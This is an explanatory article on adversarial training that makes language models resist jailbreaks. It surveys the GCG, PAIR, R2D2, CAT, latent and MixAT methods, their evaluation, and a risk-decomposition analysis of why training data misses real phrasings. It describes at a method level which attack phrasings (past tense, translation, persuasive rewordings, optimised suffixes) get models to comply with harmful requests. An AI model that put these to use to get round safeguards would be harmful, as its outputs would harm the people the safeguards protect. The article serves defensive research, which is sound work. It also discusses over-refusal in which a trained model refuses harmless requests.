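# Adversarial training of language models and the parts of the data distribution it misses

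## What adversarial training of a language model does

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model withstand hostile inputs by attacking it during training. An algorithm searches for changes to a training input that make the model fail, and training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that those changes no longer work. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a subtle change. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, they use it to prevent jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to answer a harmful request it should decline, such as a request for malware.

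Adversarially trained language models resist attack strings that a computer has optimised against them, but they may still comply when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into another language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this weakness to the training data, which they think covers too little of what people write.

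### Tokens, embeddings and refusal

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with an index number. The model first replaces each index with a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, which it looks up in a table called the embedding matrix. That vector is the token's embedding, and everything the model does afterwards is arithmetic on vectors. Tokens are discrete, but an algorithm can change an embedding by any small amount. Nearly all the resulting vectors correspond to no token, so nobody could type them.

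Given a prompt $x$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these steps,

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_i p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Refusal training works on these probabilities. It fine-tunes an existing model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the refusal becomes the likely continuation and the harmful answer an unlikely one.

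*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) cites earlier studies suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses a capability and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A harmful answer is then unlikely but still possible, and an attacker can look for a prompt that makes it more likely. The best-known automatic attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to the request and uses the model's gradients to keep swapping those tokens until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The resulting suffix usually reads as gibberish. Other attacks produce readable text. In PAIR, for example, a second language model repeatedly rewords the request based on the target model's replies.

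### One training step

The general form of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers by Aleksander Madry and colleagues in 2018. It is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output $f_\theta$ departs from the correct answer $y$. The inner loop searches the perturbation set $\Delta(x)$, the allowed changes to the input, for the change $\delta$ that gives the highest loss. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the training set $D$. For images, $\Delta(x)$ contains every change to the pixels below a fixed size.

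A chatbot has no single correct answer to defend, and it can phrase a harmful one in endless ways. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, therefore proposed a loss that later methods have kept in outline. Each training example is a triple: a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful target response $y_h$, and a refusal $y_r$. A step begins with the inner loop, which looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful response most likely:

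$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\ \log p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta).$$

Suppose the model gives the harmful response a chance of one in a million on the plain prompt and one in ten on the altered one. Plain refusal training would find almost nothing left to correct. Adversarial training corrects the one in ten. With the perturbation held fixed, the outer loop changes the weights so as to minimise

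$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term, which researchers call the away loss, pushes the model away from the harmful response. The second, the toward loss, pulls it toward the refusal. The third is computed on a separate set $D_u$ of ordinary conversations, usually from a public collection called UltraChat, and keeps the model useful. Without it, training can produce a model that refuses everything, because such a model satisfies the first two terms.

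The inner loop only raises the probability of one particular harmful response, rather than maximising the whole loss that the outer loop minimises. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, note this departure from the textbook form and leave for future work an attack that would also make the refusal less likely. The away loss falls without limit as the harmful response's probability approaches zero, so it could dominate training long after that probability has become negligible. Mazeika and colleagues instead use $-\log(1-p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta^*))$, which flattens out near zero. Xhonneux and colleagues tried that version, could not get a model that was both robust and useful, and returned to the plain logarithm with a cut-off. Hu and colleagues removed the cut-off and found that robustness improved, but nobody seems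 to have a principled way to choose among these versions.

$D$ is a finite list. Hu and colleagues call the average over it the empirical robust risk, to distinguish it from the population robust risk, which covers everything people may write.

### Where the methods attack

Mazeika and colleagues ran their attacks in token space. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), uses GCG suffixes in the inner loop, and its design is largely a response to how slow GCG is. A single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, so starting afresh for every example was impractical. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each a prompt with a harmful target, so it covers at most 180 harmful behaviours. At every update it draws eight test cases, improves their suffixes with five GCG steps against the current model, and then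 changes the model's weights. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes from all becoming alike. The run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s.

GCG, the attack used in R2D2's training, broke Zephyr-7B, a comparable open model without safety training, in 69.5 per cent of test cases, but broke the R2D2 model in only 5.5 per cent. PAIR's success rate was 58.8 per cent against Zephyr-7B and still 48.0 per cent against the R2D2 model. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may have to include several dissimilar attacks.

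Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced later in 2024, moves the attack into the embeddings. Its perturbation set lets the attack add a vector $\delta_i$ of length at most $\epsilon$ to each token's embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of an embedding. Since embeddings are continuous, the inner loop can follow the gradient directly, and ten steps are enough. They calculate that CAT needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. The harmful requests come from HarmBench's adversarial-training dataset, and the refusal is always the same short apology.

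Training a model to resist embedding attacks often helps it resist text attacks too, even though nobody can type the perturbed vectors. Across a few versions of Google's small Gemma model, Xhonneux and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation (0.99) between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a proof for a much simplified case, linear transformers that learn regression tasks from examples in the prompt. Their upper bound on the error under a suffix attack falls as the radius $\epsilon$ used in training grows. This setting is some way from a chatbot declining a request, but the proof shows how robustness can carry over from embedding space to input space.

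Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations, the vectors it passes from layer to layer. Sheshadri and colleagues do this at four layers spaced through the network, each with its own size limit, and only at the positions of the prompt. They reason that activations represent concepts more abstractly than text does, so an attack on activations may stand in for many different attacks on text. Their strongest version also attacks the embeddings. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, an attack that writes the opening words of the model's answer for it succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time before training, 13.5 per cent after refusal training alone, and 6.8 per cent after the combined method.

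Sheshadri and colleagues used mostly machine-written training requests. They had the language model Mistral-7B write new harmful requests from examples in AdvBench, an earlier benchmark, then grouped these by similarity and kept one from each group. Zephyr wrote the harmful responses and Llama 2 wrote the refusals. The AdvBench examples had limited variety; Mazeika and colleagues counted 58 distinct behaviours after merging duplicates.

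The last of the four methods mixes tokens and embeddings. *MixAT* (2025) starts from the observation that CAT centres its small ball of perturbations on the plain request, while a persuasive rewording lies well outside that ball. MixAT therefore rewords the request first and attacks the embeddings of the rewording:

$$\Delta_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\},$$

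where $R(x)$ is a set of paraphrases that another language model writes using 40 persuasion strategies. By default half the training batches start from paraphrases and half from plain requests. A costlier variant adds GCG suffixes to a tenth of the mix. The underlying harmful requests are the same as CAT's, so MixAT varies the wording of a list without lengthening it.

By 2026, papers cited R2D2 as the first success but rarely compared new methods with it. Hu and colleagues compare their method with CAT, latent adversarial training, the GCG variant of MixAT and circuit breakers, but not R2D2. Circuit breakers are a 2024 technique that diverts internal states linked to harmful output towards refusal. Prompts sampled from a generative model of text defeated all four methods on most requests. Fu and Wang try to improve CAT. Hu and colleagues draw their list of behaviours from HarmBench's training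 split and keep 16 prompts for each behaviour, 1,600 in all, which implies a list of 100 behaviours.

### How researchers measure success

Evaluation starts from a benchmark, a fixed list of harmful behaviours that the model should not exhibit. HarmBench has 510, of which 110 involve images, and it reserves 410 for testing. Attack success rate is the share of an attack's prompts that draw a response which a judge counts as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues call each such prompt a test case and take the average over all $N$ test cases $x_i$ that an attack produces for a behaviour $b$,

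$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,b\big),$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer, cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in it and 0 otherwise. They fix $T$ at 512, having found that the length of the answer alone could shift the rate by up to 30 per cent under the cruder judges of earlier papers.

Testing only one answer per test case overstates a model's robustness, because a real attacker can try again. *MixAT* reports an "at least one" rate, which counts a request as broken if any of the tested attacks breaks it, and Hu and colleagues use the same idea. Repeated sampling can also expose failures that a single answer misses. When the MixAT team drew ten answers to each prompt from a trained Llama 3, making the sampling more random barely changed the average rate of harmful answers but raised the share of prompts with at least one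 harmful answer in ten.

The judge is normally another language model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines the judge's task as comparing the response with the original harmful request, since the reworded prompt may no longer show the intent. HarmBench's judge counts a clear attempt at the behaviour, even if the code has errors, for example, but not mere discussion of it. It agreed with human labels 93.2 per cent of the time, against 69.9 per cent for the refusal-spotting rule that AdvBench used. StrongREJECT, the judge that Sheshadri and colleagues and Hu and colleagues chose, can badly overcount successes. After reading outputs by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful may have been false alarms.

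A model that refuses everything would score a perfect zero on all of these measures, so researchers test separately for over-refusal. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The following percentages for Zephyr-7B come from *MixAT*. A good defence has low numbers in the first four columns and a high number in the last.

| Training | Persuasive rewording | PAIR | GCG suffix | At least one of seven attacks | Answers XSTest requests |
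|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Latent, penalty for drifting from the original model | 62.5 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Latent, fine-tuning on ordinary chats | 30.0 | 27.5 | 20.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

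The first column overstates MixAT's robustness, because MixAT trains on the same family of rewordings. Its result on PAIR is more informative. The table also puts latent adversarial training at a disadvantage, because the MixAT team had to train those two models themselves and found the method difficult to tune on Zephyr. On Llama 3, at least one attack succeeded on 40 per cent of requests to the version that Sheshadri and colleagues released, compared with 82.5 per cent for CAT and 25 per cent for MixAT. That version also answered more of the XSTest prompts than either.

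Small differences in such tables mean little. Each rate is based on 40 requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 points. When the MixAT team attacked the same CAT model three times, the "at least one" rate was 70, 40 and 55 per cent. Three training runs of MixAT that differed only in their random seed produced models that answered 88.4, 74.0 and 62.8 per cent of XSTest. Rates are also hard to compare between papers. R2D2's rate on PAIR is 7.5 per cent here, but Mazeika and colleagues measured 48.0 per cent with a different judge inside the attack and ten times as many behaviours. Xu and colleagues object to relying on a single rate for much the same reason, and add that two attacks with equal rates may exploit quite different weaknesses.

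The over-refusal tests also showed that R2D2 had learned to refuse a style of sentence that its training prompts happened to share. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 innocuous queries in the grammar of HarmBench's behaviours, which are mostly blunt commands. R2D2 refused many of them, including a request to tell a story. It answered the story request when it was phrased as a polite question, and it answered a plainly harmful request phrased the same way. Standard knowledge tests had missed the problem because testers usually run them without chat formatting, and R2D2 refuses mainly in chats.

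## Loss on the training set, on the distribution and on the worst prompt

Researchers describe adversarial training as preparing a model for the worst case, but "worst case" can mean at least three different quantities. All of them start from the robust loss, the highest loss that the inner loop could reach from one prompt:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta).$$

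The response $y$ is a harmful one, and $L$ is high when the model is likely to give it instead of refusing. Training works on the empirical robust risk, the average of the robust loss over the $n$ prompts in the training set:

$$R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

The population robust risk is the average of the same loss over $q$, the distribution of the prompts and responses that people write:

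$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

An attacker needs only one prompt that works. Against an attacker, the relevant quantity is therefore the highest loss over the whole set $\mathcal{X}$ of prompts that somebody could write and the set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful responses:

$$R_{\max}(\theta)=\sup_{x\in\mathcal{X},\,y\in\mathcal{H}}\ \ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta).$$

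Neither average can exceed $R_{\max}$, but both can lie far below it.

In the main text of their paper, Hu and colleagues define $q$ over all natural language, but in the appendix they restrict it to pairs whose response is harmful. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful request, and that the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A model that complied with every harmful request would have a risk of 0.01 per cent over all natural language and 100 per cent over the restricted distribution. The second number is more useful, so from here on $q$ means the restricted distribution.

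### "Worst" means worst near each prompt

$R_{\mathrm{emp}}$ and $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$ take the maximum loss for each prompt and then average over prompts, so a prompt's weight depends only on its share of the training set or distribution, however badly the model does on it. A training set of two prompts with robust losses of 0 and 1 has an empirical robust risk of 0.5.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, work out exactly what such an average protects against. They compare two adversaries. One moves each data point by at most $\epsilon$. The other replaces the whole data distribution $P$ with any distribution $Q$ that lies within $\epsilon$ of it in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$. Two distributions are that close if one can be turned into the other by moving every bit of probability a distance of at most $\epsilon$. Pydi and Jog prove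 that the two adversaries do equal damage:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta)\Big]=\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[L(x)\big].$$

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) contains a proof of the same equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values.

With the training set in place of $P$, the right-hand side shows that adversarial training prepares a model only for distributions in which every prompt lies within $\epsilon$ of a training prompt. Pydi and Jog cite a remark by Bertsimas and colleagues that a ball of this kind around a finite sample never contains the true distribution if that distribution has unbounded support, meaning that there is no limit to how far out an example may lie. Prompts have a maximum length, so their support is bounded, but $q$ is still outside the ball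 if people use even one phrasing that lies farther than $\epsilon$ from every training prompt. This is almost certain with CAT's original small radius. Hu and colleagues put no effective limit on the radius, but the altered prompt still has the same number of tokens as the original, and most rewordings change that number.

The strictest evaluation scores have the same structure. The "at least one" rate of Hu and colleagues takes the maximum over five attacks for each behaviour, then averages over 100 behaviours. Other attacks and behaviours cannot affect the score.

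### Four parts of the population risk

A low training loss is useful only if the population robust risk is also low. Hu and colleagues give two reasons why it may not be: the inner loop may miss the worst perturbation, and the training data may approximate $q$ badly. The second can happen because there are too few samples or because they were not drawn from $q$, and these problems call for different remedies. Hu and colleagues describe their training set as $n$ draws from $q$, but they take the behaviours from HarmBench, a list that researchers compiled.

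Let $s$ be the distribution that the training prompts really come from. For a hand-written list this is a slightly artificial idea, and one has to imagine the same people writing more items under the same instructions. Let $R_s$ be the average robust loss over $s$, and let $\hat R$ be the loss that training actually records, using the perturbations that the inner loop happened to find. Then

$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}=\hat R+\underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{emp}}-\hat R)}_{\text{search error}}+\underbrace{(R_s-R_{\mathrm{emp}})}_{\text{finite-sample error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_s)}_{\text{selection error}}.$$

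This is exact, for any model and any training set, because the intermediate terms cancel.

Search error is never negative, since no search can find a loss above the true maximum. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The error is not visible in the training record, because a weak search and a robust model both produce a low recorded loss. With language models, part of the error comes from the design of the method. The inner loop ignores the probability of the refusal, so even a flawless search can miss the maximum of the full loss.

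Finite-sample error makes the recorded loss too optimistic, because training chooses the weights that suit these particular $n$ prompts. If the weights were independent of the sample, the error would average out to zero over repeated samples, and its typical size would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Under attack, it classified only 47 per cent of the test images correctly, about 50 points less than on the training images. Without an attack, it got about 87 per cent of the test images right. Training and test images come from the same source, so selection error cannot explain the gap. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same method reached about 90 per cent under attack with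 only a small gap, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also prove, for a simple statistical model, that robustness can take far more examples than ordinary accuracy does.

Selection error has no $n$ in it. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a standard inequality that Hu and colleagues also use gives

$$|R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_s|\le \mathrm{TV}(q,s),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $q$ and $s$ assign to any one set of prompts. Adding prompts from $s$ changes the trained weights and so may move the selection error a little in either direction, but nothing pushes it towards zero. The only reliable cure is to collect prompts in a different way.

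### How the lists differ from what people type

Researchers wrote AdvBench and HarmBench, the sources of most of the training requests described above, to cover categories of harm and did not sample them from chatbot traffic. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the most frequent words and short phrases in the two lists and found that many of them openly announce bad intent. They argue that people with something to hide seldom write like that. This is plausible, but this part of their analysis does not compare the lists with a record of real requests, so it gives no estimate of how much the lists differ from real requests.

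Their count of near-duplicates is firmer evidence of a related problem. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 89 per cent of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate in the list, compared with just over 6 per cent of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer near-duplicates, at 16 per cent of its items, compared with 3.5 per cent of the GSM8K sample used for that comparison.

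These two findings concern different parts of the decomposition. Near-duplicates add to the finite-sample error by shrinking the effective sample, since 520 requests that repeat one another teach the model little more than a much shorter list would. More varied requests from the same authors would reduce this error. If the wording is unlike what people type, that is selection error, and another 10,000 requests in the same style would not reduce it. R2D2, which learned to refuse a style of sentence, may be an example of selection error.

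Hu and colleagues describe sampling from $q$ as first drawing a harmful response, then drawing a prompt that goes with it. Selection error can arise at either step, since a training set may have the wrong mix of harmful responses or pair the right responses with the wrong prompts. MixAT's paraphrases and the sampled prompts of Hu and colleagues address only the choice of prompts. Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between their training objective and the population robust risk, but the bound assumes that the harmful responses already occur with their natural frequencies, so it does not cover errors in the choice of responses.

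Evaluation has the same two problems as training. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the attack success rate on a benchmark as an estimate of the rate on a "goal distribution" of harmful requests, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for future patients. They distinguish reliability, which concerns sampling variation, from validity, which concerns systematic mismeasurement, and they worry mainly about validity. For a fixed model with a true rate of 10 per cent, 100 independent test prompts give a standard error of 3 percentage points, and 10,000 give 0.3 points. If the prompts come from the wrong distribution, the larger test still reduces the standard error but does not remove the bias.

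They add that many papers never specify which distribution they mean, which makes the selection error impossible to define. Golchin and Wetter list StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench among the key derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench. Hu and colleagues train on behaviours from HarmBench and test on behaviours from JailbreakBench. Because these benchmarks are related, the test is a weak check on whether the original behaviours were well chosen.

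### A phrasing that the training set lacks

A small example shows how much the three quantities can differ. Suppose 1 per cent of people's harmful requests use a particular phrasing, which perturbing other prompts never produces. The model complies with these requests and refuses all other harmful ones. A harmful answer counts as a loss of 1 and a refusal as 0.

The probability that $n$ independent draws from $q$ all miss a phrasing with share $p$ is

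$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

With $n=100$, the chance that the sample misses the phrasing is 37 per cent for $p=1\%$ and 90 per cent for $p=0.1\%$. This chance depends mainly on $np$, the expected number of times the phrasing appears. A 95 per cent chance of including at least one example takes about $3/p$ prompts, which is 300 for $p=1\%$ and 3,000 for $p=0.1\%$. If the sample misses the 1 per cent phrasing, the quantities are as follows.

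| Quantity | How it treats different prompts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical robust risk | Average over the training set | 0 |
| Population robust risk | Average over the distribution | 0.01 |
| Highest loss over all prompts | Maximum | 1 |

The model scores perfectly on its training set and blocks 99% of harmful requests across the distribution, but an attacker who uses the phrasing missing from the training set succeeds every time.

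Rare phrasings can together make up a large share of requests. If harmful requests were spread evenly over 1,000 phrasings, each phrasing would account for only 0.1 per cent of them, and a random sample of 100 requests would on average miss about 90 per cent of the phrasings. How much this matters depends on how well refusal generalises. A model can refuse a request in a phrasing absent from its training data, so a missing phrasing does not guarantee a failure. Even when a phrasing is included, one example may be too few to teach the model anything.

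Now suppose the phrasing is missing because the people who wrote the training list never write that way. Its share is still 1 per cent under $q$ but zero under $s$, so the probability of missing it is $(1-0)^n=1$, whatever the size of the list. All three values in the table stay the same, but in the decomposition the missing 0.01 now counts as selection error instead of finite-sample error.

The training record looks the same in both cases. If the list's authors never use the phrasing, test results on held-out items from the training list look the same too. Only fresh prompts from $q$ would reveal the 1 per cent failure rate. Distinguishing the two errors matters in practice because the usual split of one dataset into training and test parts can detect finite-sample error but not selection error.

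### Averages and attackers

Two very different models can both have a population robust risk of 1 per cent. One has a 1 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer to each harmful prompt. The other always gives a harmful answer to 1 per cent of the prompts and never to the rest. An attacker needs about 100 attempts on average to get a harmful answer from the first model, but only one attempt with the second if they know the right phrasing.

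Better training data would not remove this difficulty. Even if a developer could sample from $q$ without limit, search perfectly, and reduce $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$ to one in a million, the model could still fail every time on a millionth of the distribution, and an attacker can search for that millionth. A risk of exactly zero would rule out failures only on prompts that have some probability under $q$, and GCG suffixes have almost none because people don't write them by accident. The population robust risk is a sensible measure of how a model behaves with ordinary users, including those with bad intentions who do not try very hard, but it does not bound what a determined attacker can do.

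Most attackers fall between these extremes, since they can try many prompts but do not know in advance which one works. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define measures for this middle ground. They start from the elicitation probability $p(x)$, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to the query $x$ shows the unwanted behaviour. Given $n$ queries from the distribution of queries in real use, the worst-query risk is

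$$\max_{1\le i\le n}p(x_i),$$

and the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once, is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^n\big(1-p(x_i)\big).$$

A third measure, the behaviour frequency, is the share of queries for which $p(x)$ exceeds some threshold. With a single random query, the worst-query risk is on average the mean of $p(x)$. As the number of queries $n$ grows, this risk rises towards the highest $p(x)$ in the distribution. A model can therefore look safe in a test with 1,000 queries and fail in a service that handles billions.

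Jones and colleagues try to predict that climb from small tests. They found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow regularly enough with the number of queries that one can fit a line to the ten highest values in a test and extend it. They had a language model write queries asking for instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared each forecast with the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The method addresses the small size of a test, but it assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues name a shift between test and deployment as a separate reason why evaluations miss failures.

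Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how small the probability of a harmful answer can be and how much it varies. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, or close to it. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent drew at least one harmful answer.

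They then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 neutral rewordings of each of 309 requests. The rewordings were not meant as attacks, but they shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million for the original to 19 per cent for the worst of the 25 rewordings. An average over the rewordings would hide much of that difference, while an attacker with the patience to try 25 ordinary phrasings would find it. Angell and colleagues give the probability that at least one of $n$ random queries has a risk above a threshold $\tau$ as

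$$1-\Pr\big[p(x)\le\tau\big]^n.$$

If a phrasing makes up 1 per cent of the distribution, 100 random draws have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, so an attacker who makes 100 random attempts has a 63 per cent chance of hitting it.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Statisticians have a general method for the case where a model will meet data unlike its training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average loss over one distribution with the highest average loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions:

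$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L\big].$$

The protection DRO gives depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. By Pydi and Jog's theorem, ordinary adversarial training is a form of DRO in which $\mathcal{Q}$ is a $W_\infty$ ball around the training set. This limits how far any single example can move. Sinha and colleagues use a less restrictive set that limits only the average transport cost, so an adversary can leave 99 per cent of the examples unchanged and move the remaining 1 per cent a long way.

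Solving this problem for a given budget $\rho$ is intractable for deep networks, so Sinha and colleagues charge the adversary a price $\gamma$ for movement instead. For a training example $z_0$, they replace the loss with

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\big\{L(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\},$$

where $c(z,z_0)$ is the cost of moving $z_0$ to $z$, typically the squared distance. If the loss is smooth and the price is high enough, the search for the best $z$ has a single peak, and simple gradient steps find it. Their main guarantee is that, with high probability,

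$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\varepsilon_n .$$

The left side is the worst average loss on any distribution within $\rho$ of $P_0$, the distribution behind the training data. The right side consists of an error $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and quantities one can compute from the training set.

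For harmful requests, such a guarantee would deal with finite-sample error and, where the search has a single peak, with search error. Here $s$ plays the role of $P_0$, so the guarantee would cover selection error only if the true distribution $q$ lay within $\rho$ of $s$. If a missing phrasing has share $p$ and lies at distance $D$ from everything in the list, $\rho$ must be at least $pD^2$ to reach it. Translating a request keeps its meaning but changes nearly all its tokens, so $D$ may be large in embedding space. A ball large enough to include the translation also contains every distribution that moves the same share of prompts equally far in some other direction. The model would have to defend against all of these distributions, even though they mostly move prompts to vectors that correspond to no text.

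The theory also falls short at the large budgets that matter here. Sinha and colleagues aim for small to moderate robustness and say that for large budgets their method becomes a heuristic like the others. They concede that the bounds may be too loose for security-critical use. Sets of distributions based on measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence avoid the implausible vectors but don't help with a missing phrasing. Around a fixed training set, these sets contain only reweightings of the existing examples, so a phrasing with no examples keeps a weight of zero.

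Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that broad sets produce overly pessimistic models, and they build a narrower set from prior knowledge. They divide the training data into labelled groups and minimise the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[L\big].$$

This protects against every mixture of the groups, since no mixture can have a higher average loss than the worst group in it. For refusals, the groups might be languages, tenses or degrees of politeness. If the phrasing in the example above were a group with its own training prompts, its failure would count as 1 in this objective, compared with 0.01 in the ordinary average. Group DRO guards against an attacker who chooses the group, but it still averages over the prompts within each group.

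Their experiments show a problem that adversarial training probably shares. Once a model fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in all groups, and taking the maximum over the groups changes nothing. In one experiment, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 100 per cent accuracy on every group in the training set, but only 60.0 per cent on the worst group in the test set. Group DRO raised the test figure to 76.9 per cent. It made no difference on a set of celebrity faces. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 65.7 to 66.4 per cent.

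Group DRO worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the model could fit the whole training set. Worst-group test accuracy then rose to 86.0 per cent for the birds, 88.3 per cent for the faces and 77.7 per cent for the language task, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. A language model that already refuses every perturbed prompt in its training set is like the fully trained bird classifier, so reweighting those prompts by group would do little unless something also kept the model from fitting them perfectly. Group DRO also needs the groups in advance, so someone has to think of a phrasing and collect prompts that use it before the maximum can include it.

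## Why robust behaviour needs more data than ordinary accuracy

The bird classifier of Sagawa and colleagues failed mainly on a rare kind of photograph. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Schmidt and colleagues had a similar but broader problem. It withstood attacks on nearly all its training images, but its test accuracy fell from 87 per cent to 47 per cent under attack. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the 50,000 training photographs, though plenty for ordinary accuracy, are too few for robust accuracy.

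### Two clouds of points

To show that such a gap can be unavoidable, Schmidt and colleagues analyse a task so simple that they can count the examples it requires. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An unknown vector $\mu$ of length $\sqrt d$, whose coordinates are therefore about 1 in size, fixes the centres of the two classes:

$$x=y\mu+\sigma g,$$

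where $g$ is random noise with a standard normal value in every coordinate. The inputs form two round clouds, one around $\mu$ and one around $-\mu$. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, which in high dimensions drowns the signal in any single coordinate.

One labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Set $w=yx$ and give every new input the sign of $w\cdot x$; with high probability, this rule is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. Now let an attacker change every coordinate of a new input by up to $\varepsilon$. Averaging $n$ examples, $w=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$, can still bring the error down to 1 per cent, but it takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, unless $\varepsilon$ is so small that one is enough. Other learning methods cannot do much better. The number of examples that robustness requires satisfies

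$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d ,$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. Below the lower limit, every method does about as badly as guessing.

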